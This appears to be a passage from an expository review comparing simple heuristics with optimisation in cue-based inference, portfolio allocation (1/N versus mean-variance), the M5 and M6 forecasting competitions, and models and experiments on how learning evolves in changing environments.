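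Plain regression is a weak benchmark when data are scarce, because it has no protection against overfitting. Chater and colleagues therefore compared take-the-best with four methods from psychology and machine learning. Two classified a new pair of cities by its resemblance to pairs already seen. The others were a small neural network and C4.5, a program that sorts cases by a branching series of questions. Pairing the 83 cities in both orders gave 6,806 comparisons. Each method learned from some of these and then predicted all of them.

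Take-the-best did better than its rivals when it learned from few examples, and almost as well as they did when it learned from most of them. Chater and colleagues are cautious about this result because so many different methods scored similarly, which they think makes the city task a poor way to tell good methods from bad ones.

Their test also included the comparisons that the methods had learned from, which favours any method that fits its own sample closely. In 2006, Henry Brighton repeated the test with cross-validation and found that take-the-best beat all its rivals at every sample size. He reported that this was the usual pattern across 20 datasets. But Chater and colleagues mention simulations by Persson and Juslin in which ridge regression, which keeps the weights small to prevent overfitting, did better than take-the-best on small samples, where conditions should suit a heuristic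 most.

Gigerenzer and Brighton traced the advantage to variance by changing one step of take-the-best. In the altered version, the agent calculates each cue's validity only from the pairs that earlier cues failed to decide, which accounts for overlap between cues. This version always fits known data at least as well as the original, but it predicted worse on the cities. They then compared the two versions in artificial environments where they knew the true relationships. The original predicted better when all the cues were closely related to the answer but differed in how often they distinguished two objects. The altered version predicted better when the cues were unrelated to one another and each outweighed all those after it, even though the original had no bias there. In both cases, nearly all of the difference came from variance. So a heuristic that provably suits an environment when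 the agent already knows the validities may still lose when the agent has to learn them.

Earlier research by Einhorn and Hogarth suggests, as a rough guide, that tallying does well when the cues explain no more than half of the variation in the answer, the cues overlap, and there are at most ten objects per cue. With nine cues, the last condition limits the sample to 90 cities.

All these contests measure the percentage of correct answers, which may differ from the score that matters to the agent. Bullock and Todd (1999), in *Made to Measure*, describe two professors who advise students choosing between job offers. One is right on 80% of the possible pairs of universities and the other on 70%, but students may do better with the second if the first tends to be wrong on the most common or most important choices. Suppose 10 decisions out of 100 are worth ten points each and the rest one point.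 An adviser who is right only on 80 of the small decisions earns 80 points, while one who is right on all ten large decisions and 60 small ones earns 160, despite being right only 70% of the time. A difference of a few percentage points in accuracy therefore doesn't settle which method an animal or a person should use.

### Heuristics as extreme priors

Gigerenzer and Brighton conclude that ignoring information can make a mind more accurate even when gathering and processing that information takes no effort. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018) reject this conclusion in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*. They argue that a heuristic succeeds because it has the same effect as a strong prior that roughly suits the environment, and that a less extreme prior would do even better.

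Their argument about tallying starts from ridge regression, which chooses the weights $w$ by the formula

$\hat{w} = \arg\min_w \left\{ \lVert y - Xw \rVert^2 + \theta \lVert w \rVert^2 \right\}$

Here $y$ holds the outcomes of past comparisons and $X$ the cues. The first term measures how badly the weights fit those outcomes, and the second penalises large weights. When $\theta$ is zero, this is ordinary regression. A larger $\theta$ is equivalent to a stronger prior belief that the weights are close to zero.

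Parpart and colleagues add the assumption that the agent already knows which way each cue points. As the prior gets stronger, all the weights shrink towards zero, but their ratios approach one. A choice between two cities depends only on which has the higher total, so the ratios matter but the overall size of the weights doesn't. With an infinitely strong prior, every cue counts equally and regression becomes tallying. Weaker priors give methods between the two.

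A different prior, which suppresses information about how the cues overlap, leads to take-the-best. When this prior is at its strongest, each cue's weight depends only on how well that cue has predicted the outcome on its own. If the agent then follows the cue with the strongest signal, it makes exactly the same choices as take-the-best.

The researchers tested the whole range between regression and tallying on the same 20 datasets. They trained on 10, 20 or 115 comparisons, omitting 115 where a dataset was too small, and averaged the results over 1,000 random splits. A prior of intermediate strength predicted best on every dataset and at every training size. The model that connects regression with take-the-best also predicted best at an intermediate strength on all 20 datasets.

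The fish counts show why a compromise can beat both extremes. Suppose someone gives a weight of $w$ to the counter's average and $1-w$ to the guesser's 10. Leaving out the noise, the error is

$9w^2 + 4(1-w)^2$

This is lowest, at about 2.8, when $w$ is 0.31, compared with 9 for the counter and 4 for the guesser. Ignoring the counts is better than relying on them completely, but using them cautiously is better than either.

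In the simulations, plain regression outperformed tallying when it was given the direction of each cue in advance. The heuristics regained their advantage when every method had to learn the directions from the training data. Much of the harm from a small sample therefore seems to come from getting a cue's direction wrong. A person who already knows that state capitals tend to be large cities is unlikely to make that mistake, whatever method they use.

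Which method does better also depends on the amount of data. In the house-price data, take-the-best beat ordinary regression after 20 training comparisons and lost to it after 100. But there were only 22 houses, which form 231 pairs, so 100 pairs would include nearly every house. The result shows that regression gains more than take-the-best from extra comparisons among familiar houses, but this may not hold for houses that neither method has seen.

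The two sides agree more than their conclusions suggest. Gigerenzer and Brighton also attribute the success of heuristics to low variance, and they cite ridge regression as a biased method that often beats unbiased ones. They show that heuristics can beat many methods people use. Parpart and colleagues consider a wider range of methods and show that it includes one better than the heuristics. They leave open whether the brain can carry out the intermediate calculations or uses heuristics as an approximation that requires less computation.

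### Where an agent could get the right prior

A better prior helps an agent only if the agent can find it. In the tests with tallying, Parpart and colleagues took the direction of each cue from the full dataset, including the comparisons they used for testing. They then tried many strengths of prior to see which predicted best. An agent that has seen only ten comparisons has no such test results. It could set some of the ten aside to compare priors, but it would then choose whichever looked best on a handful of cases, which exposes it to the optimiser's curse again.

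The prior need not be exact. With four ponds counted, any weight on the counter's average between zero and about 0.6 gives a smaller error than either newcomer alone. Experience with similar problems can suggest a reasonable weight. Suppose the newcomers know many other districts, whose averages scatter around 10 with a standard deviation of 2. The variance between districts is then 4 and the variance of the counter's estimate is 9, so Bayes' rule gives her estimate a weight of 4/(4+9), or 0.31. This is the best weight in this case because the new district differs from the usual average by a typical amount. Smith and Winkler's method of correcting for the curse also uses what a group of options has in common.

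The same prior does harm in an unusual district. Suppose the ponds there hold 25 fish on average instead of 12. The table shows the average squared error of each method, excluding the noise.

| Method | 4 ponds counted | 100 ponds counted |
|---|---|---|
| Always assume 10 | 225 | 225 |
| Use the average count | 9 | 0.4 |
| Combine the two by Bayes' rule | 109 | 1.8 |

After four ponds, the Bayesian gives too much weight to the wrong prior and does far worse than the counter. The prior matters less as the counts accumulate, so the Bayesian's error falls, while the guesser never improves. Parpart and colleagues likewise criticise heuristics because no amount of data can remove their built-in assumptions.

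Heuristics also require prior knowledge, so their defenders face a similar difficulty if they object that a Bayesian needs a prior. Someone who uses tallying must know which features to count and which outcome each one favours, and choosing between tallying and take-the-best requires knowing which suits the task. Evolution may have supplied this knowledge, but it could equally have supplied a prior. Chater and colleagues add that natural selection explains why an animal has a successful rule, but not why the rule succeeds. Explaining the success still requires an analysis of the environment and the animal's goals, just as explaining how a bird's wing works requires aerodynamics, even though the bird calculated nothing.

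The Bayesian's strongest claim, that more information never hurts, holds only if the model is correctly specified, meaning that its assumptions allow for the way the world works. An agent can be sure of this in a small world, but in a large world the true explanation may be one the agent hasn't thought of, and its prior can't give weight to that possibility. If a disease has killed most of the fish in some ponds, a fisher whose model doesn't include disease may keep waiting for fish that are no longer there.

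## Simple rules against optimisation in investing and forecasting

Anyone who divides savings among several funds has to judge them from a limited record of past returns. In 1952, the economist Harry Markowitz worked out how to calculate the optimal division, and researchers have since tested his method against simpler ones on decades of real prices. Forecasters have held similar contests since the early 1980s.

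### Two ways to divide money

Markowitz's investor wants a portfolio with a high average return and a low variance. Let $x$ list the amounts invested in each asset, $\mu$ the assets' expected returns above the riskless rate, $\Sigma$ their variances and covariances, and $\gamma$ the investor's aversion to risk. The investor chooses $x$ to maximise

$x^\top \mu - \dfrac{\gamma}{2}\, x^\top \Sigma x$

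and the solution is $x^* = \frac{1}{\gamma}\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. Economists call this mean-variance optimisation. No other portfolio can beat it by this standard if $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are correct. But an investor with 25 assets has to estimate 25 expected returns and 325 variances and covariances, and ten years of monthly data contain only 3,000 returns.

An investor following the rival rule ignores the data, puts $1/N$ of the money in each of $N$ assets, and rebalances to equal shares at regular intervals.

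DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2006), in *1/N*, use a small example to show how badly the optimiser can go wrong. Two assets both return 8% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 20% and a correlation of 0.99, so the best portfolio holds half of each. Suppose the investor mistakenly estimates the first asset's return at 9%. The formula then recommends putting 635% of the money in the first asset and selling short (borrowing and selling) an amount of the second worth 535%. The true average return is still 8%, but the standard deviation rises from 20% to about 26%. The 1/N rule would have given the right answer whatever the investor believed about the returns.

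### Fourteen optimisers against one rule

*Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compares 1/N with 14 optimising models, some of which allow for estimation error, on seven sets of monthly returns. In the 2006 draft, the researchers used each model every month to choose a portfolio from the previous 120 months of data, then recorded the portfolio's return in the following month. Their main measure was the Sharpe ratio, which divides the average return above the riskless rate by the standard deviation of returns. They also measured how much trading each model required, and the riskless return that an investor would find as attractive as the portfolio.

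None of the 14 models was consistently better than 1/N on any of the three measures. One dataset divided the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, into sectors. The best portfolio of these sectors, chosen with hindsight, had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.38, compared with 0.19 for 1/N. But when the plain mean-variance optimiser used only earlier data, its portfolio had a ratio of 0.08.

The optimiser's portfolios were also unstable. In a dataset of national stock markets, the percentage it assigned to the United States ranged from −105,096% to 32,176%. This is partly because the researchers divided the optimiser's holdings by their sum to turn them into percentages. When purchases and short sales nearly cancel, that sum is close to zero and the percentages become enormous.

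DeMiguel and colleagues then worked out how much data the optimiser would need. Let $S_*$ be the Sharpe ratio of the truly optimal portfolio and $S_{1/N}$ that of the equal division. If the investor knows the covariances but estimates the expected returns from $M$ months of data, the optimiser can expect to do better only if

$M > \dfrac{N}{S_*^2 - S_{1/N}^2}$

With values of 0.15 and 0.12, which they chose to match the American stock market, this comes to about 3,100 months for 25 assets and 6,200 for 50. Estimating the covariances too raises the figures slightly. The published paper rounds them to 3,000 and 6,000 months, or 250 and 500 years.

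These figures depend heavily on how much the optimal portfolio could gain over equal division. If its Sharpe ratio is 0.40 and that of equal division is 0.20, the requirement falls to about 320 months for 25 assets and a little over 600 for 50, even if the investor must also estimate the covariances. But the draft takes the 0.40 from portfolios chosen with hindsight, which makes optimisation look more promising than it is. In *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, Collins quotes Gigerenzer's popular retelling, in which investors must wait until the year 2500 for the mathematics to pay off, and warns that the research behind it is less clear-cut.

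### Better inputs, tighter limits and trading costs

Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010), in *In Defense of Optimization*, attribute the poor results of optimised portfolios to their inputs. A short rolling sample often implies expected returns that no sensible investor would believe, such as continued losses on shares after a bad decade. With longer samples or plausible assumptions, they found, optimised portfolios usually beat equally weighted ones. Allen, Lizieri and Satchell, in *In Defense of Portfolio Optimisation*, likewise conclude that investors with even modest forecasting ability benefit substantially from mean-variance optimisation after trading costs, though whether an ordinary investor has any such ability is a separate question. Both groups accept that the optimiser needs better information than an average of recent returns.

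In 2012, Kirby and Ostdiek objected that the design of the original test concentrated on portfolios with high estimation risk and extreme turnover. They found that mean-variance optimisation often did better than 1/N, but that trading costs could cancel the advantage.

Another remedy is to restrain the optimiser. One of the 14 models moves each asset's estimated return part of the way towards a common value, as the Bayesian fisher did with her counts. It improved only slightly on the plain optimiser. A ban on short sales has a similar effect, because it amounts to raising the estimated returns of the assets the optimiser would have sold short. The models that did best in the draft ignored expected returns and minimised the portfolio's variance, without short sales. The model ranked highest by Sharpe ratio also had to give every asset at least half of an equal share, which puts it between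 optimisation and 1/N. This agrees with what Parpart and colleagues found for cues. However, the model's advantage over 1/N was statistically significant in only one dataset.

Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the test with data up to 2023, which include the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic. They deducted trading costs of 0.5% of the value traded. At that rate, an investor who trades 1.6 times the portfolio's value every month pays 0.8% a month, about what dividing money equally among the S&P sectors was worth to an investor. The table compares monthly Sharpe ratios for the plain optimiser and 1/N. The original figures are from the 2006 draft and do not deduct trading costs.

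| Assets | 1/N, original | Optimiser, original | 1/N, to 2023 | Optimiser, to 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 sectors | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| National stock markets | 0.13 | −0.07 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| American shares grouped by size and value | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.42 |

Only the last of the three newer differences is statistically significant, and which strategy did better there depends on the measure the investor cares about. The difference favours the optimiser even after costs, but to an investor with the assumed risk aversion, the optimised portfolio was worth a riskless return of 0.34% a month, against 0.80% for 1/N.

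More strategies beat 1/N than in the original test, but none did so on every dataset and measure. No strategy consistently beat 1/N when the test used all past data instead of a fixed window, or when it held each portfolio for a year to reduce trading. The strategy that most often had a significantly higher Sharpe ratio than 1/N gives each asset an equal share of the portfolio's risk rather than of its money. It needs estimates of the covariances but not of the expected returns, which are harder to estimate. Its Sharpe ratio was higher than that of 1/N in five of the six datasets, though sometimes by very little.

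Kritzman, Page and Turkington restated their case in a 2025 article, also called *In Defense of Optimization*, on the website of the investment firm State Street. Ledoit and Wolf (2025) argue that researchers should leave out trading costs when they use portfolios to judge estimated inputs. That makes sense for a statistician comparing estimates, but an investor needs to know the return after costs. An investor with ten years of returns and no other information will still find 1/N hard to beat reliably. The evidence favours 1/N much less when the investor can forecast or estimates only risks.

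### From simple forecasts to machine learning

Spyros Makridakis, a forecasting researcher, has organised a series of open contests called the M competitions. In the first three, held between the 1980s and 2000, relatively simple methods and averages of several methods were as accurate as sophisticated ones. Averaging again worked well in the fourth, but some complex methods did better than simple ones. The winners of the third and fourth contests improved on the benchmarks by less than 10%.

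*The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) describes a much larger improvement. Walmart supplied more than five years of daily sales for 3,049 products in ten stores. Contestants predicted the next 28 days of sales for each product in each store, and the organisers also added these forecasts up by store, state and type of product, making 42,840 series in all. The main benchmark was exponential smoothing, which predicts sales from past values and gives recent ones more weight. It has very few settings, but a computer chooses them, so it isn't quite a rule of thumb.

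Of 5,507 teams, 48.4% beat a forecast that repeated the last value, and only 415 (7.5%) beat exponential smoothing. The winner, a South Korean undergraduate, YeonJun Im, had an error 22.4% lower than that of exponential smoothing. Five teams improved on it by more than 20%, and 42 by more than 15%. Another 257 teams had produced a forecast that would have beaten exponential smoothing but submitted a different one for the final ranking, probably because of misleading results in their own tests, a mistake the optimiser's curse would predict.

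Im used LightGBM, a machine-learning program that builds many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. He trained 220 models on different groupings of the data and made each forecast by averaging six of them with equal weights. The teams in second and third place also gave equal weights to the models they combined. So the most successful entrants optimised each model but used the 1/N rule to combine them.

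The best 50 teams reduced the benchmark's error by 40% on average for Walmart's total sales, but by only 3% for individual products, even though product series made up more than 99% of all the series. The competition gave equal weight to each level of aggregation, from total sales to single products, and more weight to products that brought in more money. A retailer that mainly needs to know how many units of each product to stock would gain much less from the winning methods than the headline figure suggests.

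Alroomi, Karamatzanis and colleagues (2022) point out in *Fathoming empirical forecasting competitions’ winners* that M5 was the first of these contests to contradict four decades of advice to keep methods "sophisticatedly simple". The result may at least hold for other shops, because *Exploring the representativeness of the M5 competition data* reports only minor differences between Walmart's sales and those of two other grocery chains.

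### Forecasting and investing together

The sixth competition combined forecasting and investing. Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2023), in *The M6 forecasting competition*, asked teams to predict the returns of 50 American stocks and 50 exchange-traded funds, and to choose a portfolio from them, every four weeks for a year from March 2022. Teams gave the probability that each asset's return would fall in the top fifth of the 100, the next fifth, and so on. The benchmark forecast gave each fifth a probability of 20%, and the benchmark portfolio was 1/N.

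The contest attracted 226 teams, of which 163 competed for the full year. Of these, 38 (23.3%) beat the benchmark forecast, 47 (28.8%) beat the benchmark portfolio, and 11 (6.7%) beat both. If success in the two tasks were unrelated, the expected share beating both would also be 6.7% (23.3% of 28.8%). The best forecasters tended to hold relatively inefficient portfolios, and the best investors submitted less accurate forecasts.

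One reason may be that the forecasting score rewards knowledge that doesn't help much in choosing what to buy. Suppose an asset is so volatile that it always finishes in the top or bottom fifth, with equal chances. A team that knows this can forecast a 50% chance of each and get an error of 0.20, compared with 0.24 for the benchmark, without knowing whether the price will rise or fall.

Three teams beat the benchmark forecast in all 12 rounds. If every team had an even chance in each round, only about one in 25 contests of this size would produce any such team, so these three probably had some skill. One team beat the 1/N portfolio in 11 rounds, and none beat it in all 12. Luck alone would produce a record at least as good as 11 out of 12 in about four in ten such contests.

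The 148 teams whose portfolios differed from the benchmark had an average ratio of return to risk of −3.4, with a standard deviation of 9.8, while 1/N scored 0.45. Makridakis and colleagues acknowledge that one year is too short to separate skill from luck. Not all the losing teams were careful optimisers, since 39 of the 163 made a submission at the start and never updated it.

### Why sales are easier to learn than prices

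Machine learning clearly beat the benchmark in M5, while few teams beat the benchmark in M6. The amount of relevant data explains this difference better than the forecast horizon, which was about four weeks in both competitions. The M5 teams had up to 58 million daily sales figures, and a model could learn the effect of a holiday or a price cut from thousands of products at once. Shopping habits are also fairly stable from one month to the next. Sales of a particular item in a particular store remained hard to predict, because chance matters most at that level, and the complex methods gained least there.

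The M6 teams were free to use any prices, accounts or news they could find, so the quantity of data cannot be the whole explanation. Markets also differ from shops in how people respond to forecasts. Walmart's customers still buy more at weekends after Walmart has predicted that they will. But if investors learn that an asset will soon rise, they buy it now, which raises its price and removes the opportunity. According to the efficient market hypothesis, prices already reflect all available information, so nobody can consistently beat the market by choosing stocks or timing purchases.

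Makridakis and colleagues give the example of Berkshire Hathaway, the company run by Warren Buffett. It grew much faster than the S&P 500 between 1965 and 2002, but no faster between 2003 and 2022. They suggest that the advantage disappeared because investors copied Buffett's methods once these became famous, but they also mention how large his portfolio had grown and the long period of low interest rates.

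## How environmental change affects fixed rules, learning and planning

Investors change a market by acting on what they know about it, but environments also change for reasons unrelated to anyone's decisions, as when a drought kills one food plant and spares another. Even formal models of how learning evolves define change in markedly different ways, as Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019) point out in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*. Two common views nevertheless treat change as a single thing. One is that it favours flexible agents because fixed rules go out of date, and the other is that it favours simple rules because whatever a flexible agent has learned or calculated goes out of date too.

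### Change between lifetimes and change within one

Suppose birds live for ten days and eat either red or yellow berries each day. On any day, one kind is nourishing and the other is worthless. Some birds have an innate rule, such as "eat red", which natural selection can change only over many generations. Others guess on the first day, then eat whichever kind was nourishing the day before.

If red berries are always the good ones, selection will produce birds that eat red from birth and feed well on all ten days. A learner has an even chance of eating the wrong kind on its first day, so it averages 9.5 good days. If the good kind instead varies at random from one generation to the next but stays the same throughout a bird's life, the innate rule averages only five good days, while the learner still averages 9.5. If the good kind varies at random every day, both average five, and the learner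 is worse off if learning has any drawback.

According to Bergman and Feldman's *On the Evolution of Learning* (1994), the behavioural ecologist David Stephens concluded in 1991 that learning is an advantage when events change between generations but are regular within a generation.

An environment can change in a regular way. Suppose red and yellow berries alternate daily in which kind is good to eat. A bird that eats the kind that was good yesterday will choose wrongly every day after the first. To choose correctly, it would have to eat the kind that was bad yesterday. Experience therefore helps only a bird that expects the right pattern, so learning also relies on an innate assumption about how the past relates to the future.

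### How reliable experience has to be

Suppose red berries are good in 90% of lifetimes, and a bird's first taste identifies the good kind only 80% of the time. A bird that always eats red is right more often than one that trusts its first taste. In *What makes information valuable*, McLinn and Stephens use a simple model to show that an animal should follow a signal when the signal's reliability exceeds the certainty of the environment, meaning how often the option that is usually right is in fact right.

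A cleverer bird could weigh the taste against the odds, but it would still eat red. After a taste that points to yellow, the probability that yellow is good is

$\dfrac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.2} \approx 0.31$

The ability to learn from one taste is worthless to this bird, even if it costs nothing.

Dunlap and Stephens (2009), in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, tested this question in fruit flies. Selection experiments of this kind can select flies by where they lay their eggs. The flies first encounter two fruit-flavoured media, such as orange and pineapple, one of which contains bitter quinine. Later they choose between the same two flavours without quinine, and the experimenter breeds the next generation only from eggs laid on one of them. If the selected flavour is always the one that was previously free of quinine, experience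 is perfectly reliable. If the same flavour is selected in every generation, the best action is completely fixed, and an innate preference works as well as learning.

The experiment varied the reliability of experience and the fixity of the best action over 30 generations of flies. Dunlap-Lehtilä's (2009) doctoral thesis on this work, *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory*, reports that whether learning or non-learning evolved depended on the interaction of the two. The effect of change depended on how reliable the flies' experience was, which counts against the simple idea that a changing environment selects for learning. Because the experimenters chose the patterns of change, the result shows what selection can do but not how often wild environments favour learning. Nobody can test the laboratory's evolved flies further, because they died out during the pandemic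 shutdown, according to Cognition on the Wing's *experimental evolution of cognition*.

Another experiment in the thesis varied the reliability of smells and colours separately. After 40 generations, flies learned better about whichever of the two had been reliable in their environment. *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning of learning* describes a similar specialisation in rats, which easily associate an illness with something they tasted, but not with a light or a sound. What an animal can learn is thus partly innate, which makes the contrast between learners and followers of fixed rules less sharp.

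Stable environments can also favour learning. Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference in Drosophila*, found that flies could evolve better learning even when the same choice was always the right one. One possible reason is that a strong innate preference takes many generations to evolve, and learning helps a fly choose correctly in the meantime.

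Learning may also fail to evolve where it would be useful. In *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments*, simulated animals divide their lives between learning and foraging. Their networks are random at first, so learning brings no benefit and evolution may reduce the time spent on it to almost nothing. To prevent this, the researchers gave every animal 20 learning episodes for the first 10,000 generations, then let the number evolve. Learning persisted in a wide range of environments and greatly improved the animals' scores, even though it took time away from foraging. Dunlap and Stephens (2016), in *Reliability, uncertainty, and costs in the evolution of animal learning*, advise researchers to account for this lost time when they predict whether learning will evolve.

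The biologist Draghi identifies a further obstacle, which is that a cue can mislead a whole generation at once. Suppose animals adjust their behaviour to a cue that is right 80% of the time. Those that adjust correctly leave two offspring on average, and those that adjust wrongly leave 0.1. If each animal makes its own mistakes, the average is 1.62 offspring in every generation. If all of them are wrong together in one generation out of five, the population doubles four times and then shrinks to a tenth, so it grows by an average factor of only 1.10 a generation. Animals that ignored the cue and left a steady 1.2 offspring would multiply more slowly than the others in the first case and faster in the second. Draghi shows that dispersal can overcome the problem, since relatives living in different places are less likely to make the same mistake at the same time.

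### When an extra response does harm

In *The Origin of Predictable Behavior* (1983), the economist Ronald Heiner asked when an agent should add a new response to its existing routine. Let $p$ be the chance that the response is right in the agent's present circumstances. The agent uses it with probability $r$ when it is right and with probability $w$ when it is wrong. Compared with the routine, it brings a gain of $g$ when right and a loss of $l$ when wrong. Its average effect is

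$p\,r\,g - (1-p)\,w\,l$

which is positive only if

$\dfrac{r}{w} > \dfrac{l}{g} \cdot \dfrac{1-p}{p}$

Suppose the response is the right choice in one decision out of ten, gains and losses are equal, $r$ is 0.8 and $w$ is 0.2. The ratio of $r$ to $w$ is 4, but the condition requires more than 9. In 100 decisions, the agent will on average use the response correctly eight times and wrongly 18 times, so it does worse than an agent without the response. The bird faced the same odds with its first taste. When gains and losses are equal and the evidence is equally accurate in both circumstances, Heiner's condition reduces to the one McLinn and Stephens give for signals.

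Heiner's example does not refute the dominance argument, which implied that an extra option can never hurt an optimiser. An optimiser that knew $p$, $r$ and $w$ would realise that the response was probably wrong even when the evidence favoured the response, and would stick to the routine. The extra option hurts an agent that trusts its evidence too much, perhaps because it overlooks how rarely the response is right.

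An agent might also use the response only when two independent signals both indicate that it is appropriate. Then $r$ falls to 0.64 but $w$ falls to 0.04, so the ratio rises to 16 and the response is worth having.

Environmental change can make Heiner's condition easier or harder to meet. If the circumstances that suit the response become more common and $p$ rises to 0.3, the required ratio drops from 9 to about 2.3, so a single signal is enough. But if change makes the signals less informative, so that $r$ is 0.6 and $w$ is 0.4, $r/w$ is only 1.5 and the agent should keep to its routine.

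Agents cannot make such estimates for changes they have never thought of. In *On the Optimality of Coarse Behavior Rules* (1985), Richard Bookstaber and Joseph Langsam argued that coarse rules, which ignore distinctions the agent is able to make, can be best when the agent's model leaves out some of what may happen. A finely tuned response relies on details of the familiar environment that may not last.

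In the fishing example, the policy tuned to evenly stocked ponds beats the blank-spell rule by 0.12 when the ponds are evenly stocked, but trails it by 0.56 when they are clustered. The rule therefore does better on average when the chance of clustered ponds exceeds about 18%. An optimiser given this probability could compute a policy that accounts for both cases, but one whose model omits clustered ponds could not. Selection can favour the blank-spell rule without foresight, provided the agent's ancestors experienced similar changes.

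A coarse rule can still fail when the environment changes. "Eat red" is a very coarse rule, and a bird that follows it will starve if only yellow berries are good. The blank-spell rule copes with the change because it still responds to what the player finds at each pond.

### Rules that look irrational in the laboratory

A honeybee that has come to expect a 50% sugar solution is more likely to abandon a 20% solution than a bee that has only ever had 20%. This seems irrational, because the 20% solution is worth the same to both bees. Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues argue in *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments* that many such oddities come from rules that evolved where conditions vary but are autocorrelated, meaning that they tend to resemble conditions nearby or in the recent past. In such environments, what happened earlier is evidence about what will happen next,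 but laboratory tests usually remove this connection.

The basic model has two states, such as plentiful and scarce food, each with a fixed daily probability of switching to the other. If the probability of switching from plentiful to scarce food is 0.1 a day, periods of plenty last ten days on average. Conditions are positively autocorrelated when the two switching probabilities add up to less than one.

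One model that Fawcett and colleagues review explains why an animal might seem too optimistic about predators. The animal must survive a certain number of days before it can breed, and it cannot tell whether predators are common or rare. Suppose the two cases are equally likely and the animal can either spend most of its time hiding or forage normally. Hiding is safer when predators are common, but when they are rare it only makes the animal weaker. The chances of surviving one day might be as follows:

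| | Predators rare | Predators common |
|---|---|---|
| Hide | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Forage | 0.99 | 0.70 |

Over a single day, hiding is the better choice, with an average survival rate of 88.5% against 84.5% for the alternative. Suppose the animal must survive for 20 days and the number of predators varies independently from day to day. The chance of surviving all 20 days is then the daily average raised to the 20th power, and hiding is still better, at 8.7% against 3.4%.

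Now suppose the number of predators stays the same for all 20 days. If they are common, the animal will almost certainly die whatever it does, since even hiding gives it only about a 1% chance of survival. If they are rare, it has an 82% chance of surviving by foraging and a 54% chance by hiding. Averaged over the two cases, the chance of survival is 41% for foraging and 28% for hiding. The animal's choice makes much difference only when predators are rare, so it should behave as though they were. With these numbers, hiding is better if the animal has to survive for up to seven days, and foraging is better from eight days onwards. Fawcett and colleagues note that weaker autocorrelation favours a weaker bias.

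This animal need not have any false belief about predators, although an experimenter who varied the danger independently each day would conclude that it underestimated the danger. An explicit optimiser trying to survive all 20 days would also forage, whereas one that maximised its chance of surviving each day separately would hide and would usually die sooner. The model therefore shows the advantage of a rule that suits the whole period over a calculation that covers only one day. In the experimenter's version, an optimiser that knew about the new conditions could switch to hiding, but an animal with a fixed rule would go on foraging.

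Autocorrelation can also explain why adding a third option sometimes changes an animal's choice between two others. A well-fed animal can rely on a safe but meagre source of food if a rich and dangerous one will still be there in an emergency. If it won't, the animal may have to take more risks now to keep its reserves up. In a laboratory test, the extra option doesn't indicate what will be available tomorrow, but the animal may respond as if it did.

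Fawcett and colleagues also discuss a claim by Waksberg and colleagues that inconsistent choices could outcompete rational ones even without autocorrelation. In the model behind the claim, no animal could take its current energy reserves into account. This excluded the optimal rule, so inconsistent choice outcompeted only a restricted set of alternatives.

A theorist could probably invent an environment in which almost any bias was useful. Fawcett and colleagues accept that explaining a bias is not enough and propose comparing species. They expect some biases to be stronger in animals that eat short-lived, clumped food, such as fruit or nectar, than in grazers. Researchers have found the honeybee's sensitivity to past conditions in bumblebees, starlings and various mammals, but not in goldfish, toads, pond turtles, chickens or pigeons. This pattern could equally reflect differences in ecology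 or in inherited nervous systems.

### Contests between learners and non-learners

Thomsen and Rasmussen (2023), in *Dynamics of Darwinian versus Baldwinian versus Lamarckian evolution*, simulated competition between agents that learn and agents that do not. Each agent has a string of ten bits, and so does the environment. The more bits match, the faster the agent gathers resources, and it divides in two once it has enough. The three types differ in what happens to the string:

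- **Darwinian agents** keep the same string for life. Only copying errors at division, at a rate of 1%, can change it.
- **Baldwinian agents** try flipping bits during their lives and undo any flip that reduces their income. Their offspring inherit the original string, not the improved one.
- **Lamarckian agents** learn in the same way but pass the improved string on.

In the standard set-up, an agent needs ten units of resources to divide, and each attempt at learning uses 0.1 units. When the environment never changed, a population of Lamarckian agents improved much faster than Darwinian or Baldwinian populations. It lost this lead when an attempt at learning used nearly as many resources as dividing, or when Thomsen and Rasmussen capped how often agents could experiment at a hundredth of the standard limit. Baldwinian agents improved faster than Darwinian ones at first but later fell behind,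 because they kept spending resources on experiments when there was little left to discover. Lamarckian agents could pass on a reduced tendency to experiment, and in the standard run they eventually stopped learning. Learning can therefore help even in a constant environment, provided that agents are not yet well adapted to it and can stop learning once they are.

Thomsen and Rasmussen then scrambled the environment every 100 steps and raised the resources needed to divide to 50 units. Over 20 runs, Lamarckian agents matched 67% of the bits on average, Baldwinian agents 60% and Darwinian agents 52%. A random string matches 50% on average, so natural selection alone barely improved on chance. An agent with half its bits right needs about 50 steps between divisions, so selection has only about two generations to act before the next change.

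In these populations, each attempt at learning used resources, but having the ability to learn did not. In a further contest, 100 agents of each type competed for the same space. Baldwinian agents needed more resources to divide than Darwinian agents by a set factor, and Lamarckian agents needed more than Baldwinian agents by the same factor. In a constant environment, Lamarckian agents usually won when that factor was below 1.8, so they could win even when they needed about three times as many resources to divide as Darwinian agents. Above 1.8, Baldwinian agents often won if learning took few resources, and Darwinian agents won if it took many.

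Whether learners did well in changing environments depended on the resources they needed to learn and divide. When all three types needed the same amount to divide, Lamarckian agents dominated. When that requirement differed by a factor of only 1.2, Baldwinian or Darwinian agents dominated the environments that changed most often and most drastically, and which of the two dominated depended largely on the resources needed for learning. When learners needed a lot of resources for both learning and dividing, Darwinian agents dominated the changing environments, while Lamarckian agents still often won in constant or nearly constant ones.

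Thomsen and Rasmussen acknowledge that these results contradict their hypothesis that Lamarckian agents would do best under change. A likely explanation is that a drastic change leaves every agent with about half its bits right, whatever its ancestors learned, so the type that needs the fewest resources to divide multiplies fastest. Small changes leave most inherited knowledge intact, and the Lamarckian agents did well under them at every resource requirement the researchers tried.

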